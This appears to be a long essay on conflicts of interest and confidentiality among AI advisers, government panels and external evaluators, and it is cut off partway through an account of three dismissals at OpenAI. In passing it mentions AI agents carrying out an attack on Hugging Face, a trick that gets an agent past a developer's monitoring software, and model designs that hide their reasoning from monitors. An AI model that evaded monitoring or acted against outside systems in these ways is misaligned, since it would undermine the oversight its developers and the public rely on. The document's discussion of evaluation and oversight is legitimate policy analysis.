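Advisers also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth. Their suggestions exceeded that figure by $3.32 when their conflict stayed secret and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more.

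The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate when they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead somebody who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported follow-up studies in which participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned their advice down after disclosure.

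Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would gain only if the listener picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of listeners followed the advice if the adviser did not disclose her interest, and 81% followed it if she did. Disclosure made listeners trust the advice less, but rejecting it would have hinted that the adviser was corrupt.

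A more precise warning may not help much either. In a test mentioned in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only a vague warning like those in companies' small print. The students' answers shifted towards the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. The model statement above would tell a committee what to be careful about, but members might still find it hard to disregard the researcher's opinion.

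Sah repeated the main experiment from the 2011 paper, in which advisers helped people estimate house prices. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no effect on the listeners' estimates, but when she combined her data with the original study's, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms listeners.

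### When disclosure helps

Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three examples. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, Church and Kuang when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah in medical settings with a strong norm of putting patients first.

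Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to identify. In Koch and Schmidt's, for example, advisers knew the true value to within a very narrow range, and many gave advice outside it. Real advisers usually work in grey areas where a biased opinion is also defensible. Cain was defending his own research, but the objection is fair, and Church and Kuang acknowledged that their punishments were more reliable than real ones would be.

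Disclosure and the fear of embarrassment could keep an AI evaluator honest about test scores, which others can check. But when she judges a safety plan, her position is closer to that of Cain's advisers.

In the prize-draw studies, people resisted bad advice better when they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from somebody other than the adviser. A parliamentary committee can easily arrange all three conditions. Its clerk can circulate a list of the researcher's interests before she arrives, and the members can discuss her evidence after she leaves.

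A second witness without a conflict of interest could also help in some cases. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people properly discounted a conflicted adviser only when they heard from an unconflicted one at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. The committee can call both experts to the same session and publish their interests, but it may still be unable to recognise bias in advice on a technical question.

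The most encouraging results come from letting advisers avoid conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help people estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired again. They overstated the number by 92 dots on average when they disclosed the conflict, compared with 29 when it stayed secret.

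In the next experiment, advisers could choose between pay that rewarded accuracy and riskier but potentially higher pay that rewarded overestimates. The conflicted pay was chosen by 63% of advisers when nobody would find out, but by only 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of listeners who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% took the conflicted pay when they could keep it secret and 16% when they had to disclose it. Only 23% took it when disclosure was optional, perhaps because listeners would learn if an adviser had chosen to say nothing.

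In AI, this suggests that a disclosure rule helps most before anyone signs a contract. An adviser who knows that a public register will list her retainer and its amount may decline it. The rule helps much less with an evaluator who depends on a developer for access, because she can't do the work without that tie.

Disclosure has had mixed results outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), by the economists Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy, summarises studies of American laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors there prescribed fewer branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies began to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that published this information, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100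 and rose for those who had accepted more. A public register of AI advisers might similarly discourage people from accepting small fees while the largest retainers continued to grow.

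## Rules for outside experts who advise governments

Evaluators and think tanks mostly write their own rules on conflicts of interest, but an expert who accepts a post from a public body must also follow official rules, which vary widely. The adviser in the earlier example could not join the European Union's scientific panel on AI while she kept her $60,000 retainer. But the United Nations' scientific panel on AI includes people who work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

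The table compares five sets of rules. The American row covers both committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law on outside advice to the US government, and the ethics rules that apply to many of their members.

| Rules | Who is covered | What they must declare | What the rules forbid | What the public can see | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Posts and research support from the past five years, shares above €10,000 in one company, relevant family interests | Working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect independence | Names, CVs, declarations and most opinions | The European Commission, which can dismiss members |
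| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | All conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards | Working for the UN, but not working for a developer | Names and short biographies | The founding resolution names nobody |
| US advisory committees | Committees with members from outside the federal government | Finances, usually in a confidential report | For many members, work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver | Most meetings and records, but not the confidential reports | Courts, ethics officials and prosecutors |
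| UK public bodies | Board members | Relevant private interests | Taking part in decisions in which they have an interest | A register of interests | The body and its sponsoring department |
| UK former ministers | Ministers for two years after they leave office | Any new job they want to take | Using privileged information and, usually, lobbying for the new employer | A letter setting out the conditions | An independent adviser, without legal penalties |

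### The European Union's panel

The EU AI Act's *Article 68* sets up a panel to help enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, and requires its experts to be independent of every AI provider. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert about a risky model. The member leading a task can also request information from a developer if a third of the panel supports it, though the AI Office may refuse the request.

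The regulation defines independence narrowly. During the two-year term, an expert may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. An earlier draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

The adviser would therefore have to give up her retainer, but the regulation would not automatically require her to sell her $400,000 in shares. She would have to declare them on the form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). Officials could then reject her, or appoint her but exclude her from particular meetings, drafts and votes. Giving up the retainer would remove the larger of her two stakes in the mild bill discussed earlier. If a measure halved the developer's value, however, her shares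 would be the larger stake, and that stake would remain unless officials stepped in.

The ban also applies only to the expert, not to her employer. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, runs Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations. The contracts are Apollo's, so he can apparently comply with the ban as written while his organisation earns money from companies the panel helps to supervise. However, the declaration form covers past posts and support for an expert's research organisation. The public can read these declarations, and officials can use them to keep a member off tasks that involve a client.

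### The United Nations' panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began its three-year term in February 2026. It summarises research for governments and does not enforce any rules, so a conflict of interest on it should do less direct harm than one on the EU panel.

Diplomats strengthened the disclosure rule for members during negotiations. A June 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. That August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required full disclosure but dropped those three adjectives. The resolution allows no more than two members with the same affiliation. It does not bar developers' employees from membership, require anyone to publish the declarations or specify when a member should stand aside.

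The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. Readers can easily see where they work, but not what shares they hold. The adviser could join this panel while keeping her shares and her retainer, and the public might never learn of either.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal. They say they do not doubt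 the members' integrity, and they disclose that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

Ties to a government, as well as to a company, can create a conflict of interest. Ukraine raised concerns about an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A rule that covered only ties to developers would miss an expert who depended on a government.

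### Eric Schmidt and the American commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and open government, the commission closed all its full and working group meetings to the public for its first year.

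EPIC sued in 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that freedom of information law applied to the commission, according to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). In June 2020 he ruled that FACA also applied, so the commission had to announce its meetings in advance, hold them in public and release records, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020).

When the commission published its final report in March 2021, the public had been able to attend its meetings for less than a year. EPIC (2021) obtained some of Schmidt's internal emails later that month. The two sides settled the case in July.

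The lawsuit over secrecy let the public watch meetings after June 2020, but it did not reveal the commissioners' investments. Viewers could not tell from the meetings which recommendations might make the chairman, Schmidt, richer. In 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, without disclosing them publicly. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules. Both statements can be true, because American advisers commonly report their finances to ethics officials in confidence.

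### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's digital minister until May 2022. He then became an adviser to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023, and owned shares in it. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed him to a committee on generative AI. Mistral's chief executive and Barral were members too. O was also arguing publicly against strict EU rules for models like Mistral's.

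O denied having a conflict of interest and said he had followed the conditions set by France's ethics authority for public office. Those conditions restricted his contact with his former government colleagues and were meant to stop him from seeking influence for a private employer. But the government itself had asked him for advice on Mistral's industry. Rules for former ministers can do little when the government seeks their advice, so the government needed a separate rule on who could join the committee.

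O's title of former minister could have led people to think he was there to speak for the public. The committee's defenders could say that everyone knew it included industry figures. That is fair for Mistral's chief executive, because his job title made his interest clear, but O's title did not.

### Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic. The government said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built advanced AI models or tools to make them safe.

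Recusal would have been almost useless here, because the taskforce existed to examine the companies he would have had to avoid. Selling the shares was a better remedy, but the promise covered only some of his investments, so the taskforce's work could still have helped or hurt other AI companies he owned shares in.

Three years later, the government tried recusal with Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, including AI. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to join Anthropic, according to the science minister's letter to a parliamentary committee (McDonald, 2026). They agreed that he could remain chair if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company.

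His new job became public on 2 September. Four days later he decided to resign, writing that he did not want it to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does".

Tom Darling, a campaigner, called the original plan "completely untenable" in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. His best argument was that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British start-ups that Anthropic might want to buy. A chair who recuses himself from a vote still remembers what he has read. Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign.

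McDonald let Clifford stay on until 6 November under tighter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that period, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. These terms are better because outsiders can check whether ARIA has signed a partnership, but not whether Clifford has used something he knows. But if the department thought them necessary for two months, it is hard to see why weaker ones would have been enough indefinitely. The chair of the parliamentary committee said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

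### Rishi Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

Rishi Sunak was prime minister when Hogarth took over the taskforce. He left office in July 2024 and became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which at the time advised former ministers on new jobs, set conditions for each post.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic barred him from lobbying or contacting the British government on the company's behalf, and from advising the company on government contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics, but not on matters that conflicted with his time in office. These limits lasted two years from the day he left office, while a ban on using privileged information had no end date.

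The two years started in July 2024, so most of the conditions expired in July 2026, only about nine months after Sunak's appointments became public. The expired conditions no longer prevent him from lobbying for Anthropic, although a separate rule bans members of Parliament from paid lobbying. Counting the two years from when a minister leaves office makes more sense for confidential information, which goes out of date, than for personal contacts, which may last much longer.

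ACOBA did not think the Anthropic job could reasonably be seen as a reward. The government knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company, and his only recorded meeting with it was a 2023 discussion that several business leaders attended. His government had closer dealings with Microsoft. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his Microsoft job notes that he had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company and that it was a major government supplier. ACOBA nevertheless set almost identical conditions for the two jobs.

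Sunak said he would give his pay from both jobs to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. As with the adviser's pledged shares, donating the pay removes most of the personal profit, but he still has an interest in the payments continuing.

His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined Anthropic's external affairs team in May 2025. ACOBA warned that he might be seen to offer the company unfair access to government. ACOBA considered each application separately, so its system was not designed to assess the significance of one developer hiring several people from the same circle.

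ACOBA could not stop anyone from taking a job or punish those who ignored its advice. It closed on 12 October 2025, three days after the government published the letters to Sunak. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over cases involving ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving officials. Darling wants a cooling-off period set by law. That would have more force than ACOBA's advice, but a one-year period would still have let Sunak take both jobs when he did.

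### What strict exclusion costs

The usual objection to a strict ban is that it would leave too few people who understand the subject. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) to the European Commission, argues that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed, and predicts that the Commission would easily find enough excellent, impartial academics. The letter also quotes an American official who said it is "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". He was speaking about a range of fields, but if he is also right about AI, ICCL's prediction looks optimistic.

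The Commission filled all 60 places in June 2026, mostly with academics, according to its page on the panel. This is good evidence that a ban on developers' employees and contractors leaves enough qualified people for one panel. It is weaker evidence that the complete ban ICCL wanted would do so, since the panel includes people like Hobbhahn whose organisations work for developers.

A complete ban might leave very few experts in some specialities. The Commission asked for expertise in eight areas, including cyber attacks and the measurement of computing power. Sixty experts with one speciality each would average 7.5 per area. If the ban excluded, say, half of them and the Commission couldn't replace them, the average would fall below four. Many experts cover more than one area, but some areas would probably lose more people than others. The ban would do the most damage in testing unreleased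 models, because testers need developers' cooperation.

Nationality rules shrink the pool further. At least 48 of the 60 members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including experts from the United States and Britain, where many leading evaluators work. Some of the shortage that people blame on conflict rules may therefore come from other requirements, which governments could relax if they valued independence more.

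The UN had more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places, according to Euronews (2026). It seems unlikely that the UN had to appoint developers' employees for lack of anyone else, even though many candidates were presumably unsuitable and it had to balance regions, sexes and disciplines. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, serves on both the UN and EU panels, which suggests that the shortage is mainly of famous experts.

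Governments can also reduce their need for insiders by giving independent experts access to information. An academic on the EU panel who has never worked with a developer can request that developer's documents through the AI Office. This would replace some of the inside knowledge lost under a strict ban, provided the AI Office grants such requests and developers answer them fully.

### Hearing experts without appointing them

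A government can also hear experts with conflicts of interest as witnesses without letting them decide anything. Witnesses answer questions and leave, while committee members help choose the questions, hear the private discussion, draft the conclusions and vote.

The EU's rules already allow its scientific panel to hear from outsiders. If at least three members ask, the panel's chair can arrange a hearing, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The EU also has a separate advisory forum of 174 people, including some from industry, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). ICCL suggested that if the Commission ran short of independent experts, it should put experts with conflicts of interest on the forum instead of the panel.

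If the adviser appeared as a witness, the panel would still get her technical knowledge, and she could not weaken a recommendation after the hearing. But she could still mislead the panel. If she were the only person there who had tested a model, members might adopt her opinion, and her lack of a vote would make little difference. The arrangement works only if some members know enough to question her.

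The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows another weakness. The code tells developers how they can comply with parts of the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and developers were formally among hundreds of participants who gave their views. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access, including special workshops with the experts in charge. They also objected that consultants the Commission hired to help with the drafting had commercial interests in AI.

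The Commission publicly explained that it held the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Developers had no vote on the text, but they had more of the drafters' time than other participants did. Asking companies whether they can carry out a rule is reasonable, and minutes let others see what the companies said. But a civil society group that reads the minutes afterwards cannot correct a misleading claim while the drafters are still discussing it.

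The explanation also leaves out the consultants. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments for a busy chair can influence a text more than most witnesses by choosing which comments to put first. A rule that keeps people with conflicts out of decisions should therefore cover the staff and contractors who prepare the papers, as well as the experts named on them.

Hearings are also slow. On 9 October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. In an emergency like that, a panel may need someone who knows the system to stay for the whole discussion. American ethics law lets officials grant a waiver to an advisory committee member if the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. A European or British waiver could cover only one incident, require officials to publish their reasons, and bar the expert from voting.

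## Confidential information and the right to publish

Officials may call an expert into an emergency meeting because she knows a system well, and then learn that her contract forbids her to describe it. The contract may protect the public by keeping a dangerous technique secret, or it may protect the developer from criticism. If she can say only that she cannot discuss the system, officials cannot tell which.

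### Four kinds of secret

Suppose an evaluator learns four facts while visiting a developer's office. The developer's next model has a new design that lets it reason without writing down most of its steps. One trick still gets an AI agent past the developer's monitoring software. An engineer told her in private that his manager had discouraged him from reporting a fault. The developer has missed its deadline for a safeguard it promised the public.

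The developer might call all four "confidential", but the reasons for secrecy are very different.

| Kind of information | Example | Whom to keep it from | Who should still learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The new design | Rival developers | Evaluators and regulators who can keep it secret, and the public in general terms if it affects safety |
| Hazardous information | The trick | Anyone who might use it | The developer at once, government security staff, and the public once the developer has fixed the flaw |
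| Personal or stakeholder confidence | The engineer's remark | His manager, and anyone else who might punish him | People he has agreed to tell |
| Embarrassing fact | The missed deadline | Nobody | Everyone who relied on the promise |

People worried about AI risk have their own reason to respect trade secrets, because a leaked training method could help every developer move faster. Some hazardous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, stays dangerous indefinitely, while details of a flaw in monitoring software are dangerous only until someone fixes it. A personal confidence belongs to the person who shared it, so a developer has no right to demand the name of an engineer who spoke in confidence. Personal confidences also include customers' data and what a diplomat says in a closed meeting.

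The fourth kind deserves no protection, but it is often mixed with the others. A sentence about the missed deadline may also mention an unreleased model, which gives the developer a respectable reason to cut it. An evaluator can ask whom the sentence would harm, and how. If the only harm is that people would think less of the developer, she should publish it. If the sentence also reveals a design, she can remove that detail and still report the failure.

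That is not always possible. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. The new design in the notebook is an example, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning is harder to monitor.

Evaluators also have secrets, including unpublished test questions like those in FrontierMath. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing do too little to protect these secrets.

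### How an adviser can reveal a secret without stating it

Suppose an adviser works for two rival developers, Company A and Company B, and also briefs a government department. Company A has shown her an unreleased model that can carry out a long cyberattack on its own.

Company B asks her to criticise its research plan, which includes one of the techniques behind that model. She used to tell everyone that the technique was a waste of time. Now she criticises the rest of the plan and doesn't mention the technique. Company B knows how outspoken she normally is and may guess why she is silent.

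A denial can reveal just as much. If a journalist asks her every month whether she is testing a model for Company A, she might truthfully answer no eleven times and then decline to comment. The journalist could then guess that she probably is. METR similarly warns its staff against confirming that they do not have access to something, because listeners can work out the rest by elimination.

Forecasts can also reveal confidential information. In June the adviser tells the department there is a 20% chance that a model will carry out such an attack by the end of the year. In July, after visiting Company A, she says 80%. An official who knows about the visit can easily work out what she saw. If she kept to 20%, she would protect the secret but give the government an estimate she no longer believed. METR also cautions staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which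 they may have inside knowledge.

The best remedy is to adopt a standard answer before there is anything to hide. If she never says whether she has access to a model, the journalist can't infer anything from her refusal. She can also avoid having to fake a forecast by never giving one on subjects where a client might show her confidential information, though those are probably the forecasts the department most wants from her.

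### METR's confidentiality policy

METR works with rival developers and with governments, so it faces this problem constantly. In February 2026 it described its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". It covers METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as access to unreleased models.

METR's strictest rules apply to unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation know which developer is involved. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it means, and they call its maker the "playful-panda lab". Nobody else at METR can run the model through METR's systems or read its output.

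METR staff put the confidentiality level at the start of document and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember it. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, and warns staff about poor soundproofing and calendar entries that appear on room-booking screens.

These precautions are reasonable for an organisation that holds several developers' secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

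Information silos may hinder research. A researcher who notices strange behaviour in one developer's model may be unable to ask whether a colleague has seen the same thing in another's. METR can reduce this problem by giving a few senior people access to information from multiple projects, but a mistake by any of them could then do more harm.

### What the rule on public comment costs

When METR's staff comment on developers, they should use only public information and say so. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or compare two models' scores. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task".

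The rule makes sense because listeners learn something about unreleased models when people known to test them make a sweeping statement. Relying on public evidence also lets others check a comment.

But an adviser to the public can mislead people by following this rule. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks her whether developers could catch an agent trying to escape from their systems. Published tests suggest they could, but last week she watched a confidential test in which one developer failed. If she follows the rule and summarises only the published tests, everything she says will be accurate, but the committee will come away with the wrong idea, because members invited her for her inside knowledge and will assume her answer reflects it.

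She can correct that assumption by saying, "I am relying only on published evidence, and you should not take my answer as a hint about anything else I have seen." She would need to say this every time, because saying it only sometimes would itself be a hint. This approach is honest, but the committee learns little more than any diligent reader of the published tests could have told it.

An evaluator can be much more useful to a legislative committee if she has already published what she found. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack, about a month after METR published its report on the attack. What a committee can learn from an evaluator therefore depends heavily on what her contract with the developer lets her publish.

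### From secrecy to partial publication

In its first evaluations, METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. METR later explained that it had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings" to anyone outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect decisions about release. It asked people not to say that it had audited the models.

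In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where it had also agreed not to criticise them.

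A non-disparagement clause, or ban on criticism, is much harder to defend than a non-disclosure agreement, which at least protects specified information. The ban stops a former employee from criticising the company even if she relies entirely on newspaper reports. It also misleads the public, who may take her silence to mean that she has no complaints.

OpenAI published parts of its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts treat both the contract terms and an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a finding may be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

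OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for mistakes is sensible, but a developer needs only a right to comment to do that. If it must approve the text, it can win any disagreement about what is accurate.

Anthropic tried a different arrangement with METR, which reviewed the company's risk reports and commented publicly on what the company had redacted from them. For the first review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) read the full version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but they could read the opinion of an outside reviewer who had seen them. The reviews were narrower than an investigation because METR was assessing a case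 that Anthropic had made for itself.

METR had more freedom in the trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in its public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies had no editorial control. METR stated that, apart from any cases noted in the report, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

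That statement is useful because readers learn from it how much the redactions matter without learning what was redacted. But it could not cover any company that had used its right to withdraw silently.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

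OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

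Changes of emphasis are harder to assess than redactions because readers can see a blacked-out passage and ask about it, but they can't tell that a sentence used to be blunter. Evaluators who want to accept comments on tone could publish the developer's comments beside the report, with any secrets removed.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Amodei and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom in September 2026 but had not settled the terms. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

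Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

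Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

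OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the contracts it had published 11 months earlier, which required its written approval before publication. Either OpenAI had since offered better terms or its reply referred only to the new talks. Reuters had also seen an unnamed developer's contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent.

In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators demanded control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Having employees watch the evaluators would undermine the private interviews, because staff are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of colleagues.

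The ban on working inside two developers at once would do little damage if it applied to individuals, since METR already separates its project teams. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could work inside only one developer at a time, and there might be nobody else available to examine the others.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It was developing three levels of access, which Reuters described.

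| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge it | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | Similar to the second tier | METR |

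The first tier is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own policy, which bars developers from removing results just because they are unflattering. Anthropic may never try to do so, but its right to withhold approval would allow it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review, a generous offer that also gives SecureBio a reason to be tactful until then.

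METR's terms are much stronger. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or safety practices, though it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can redact them, while the later Reuters report says METR cannot see them at all. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* supports the Reuters account, at least for architecture. It reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR but excluded model architectures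 because of the high risk of a leak.

This affects what METR can find out. If METR could see a design but not publish it, METR could still warn that the design made a model harder to monitor. If it can't see the design, it may have to rely on Anthropic's description or infer the problem from the model's behaviour.

### Redactions in practice

On 22 October METR reported the first results under the new terms, from a pilot at OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and they found several new weaknesses. According to the Journal, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings METR could otherwise have shared. If those passages described weaknesses that OpenAI had not yet fixed, the redactions were sensible, and OpenAI should be able to lift them later.

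METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions of three weeks earlier. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

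METR used its right to disclose redactions by opening the report with an account of them and including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is respectable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between developers worse. But readers lose a lot by not seeing the evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain, so other experts might have interpreted it differently. One remedy would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute under the same promise of secrecy, and publish whether it agreed with METR.

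### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on the grounds that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI actually fired them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

The dispute began over new AI designs that would write out less of their reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, people at several companies discussed the new designs, and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid them. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss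 it with Greenblatt and that he first removed the company's secrets.

METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI made Korbak the technical contact for the investigation. Korbak says he and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

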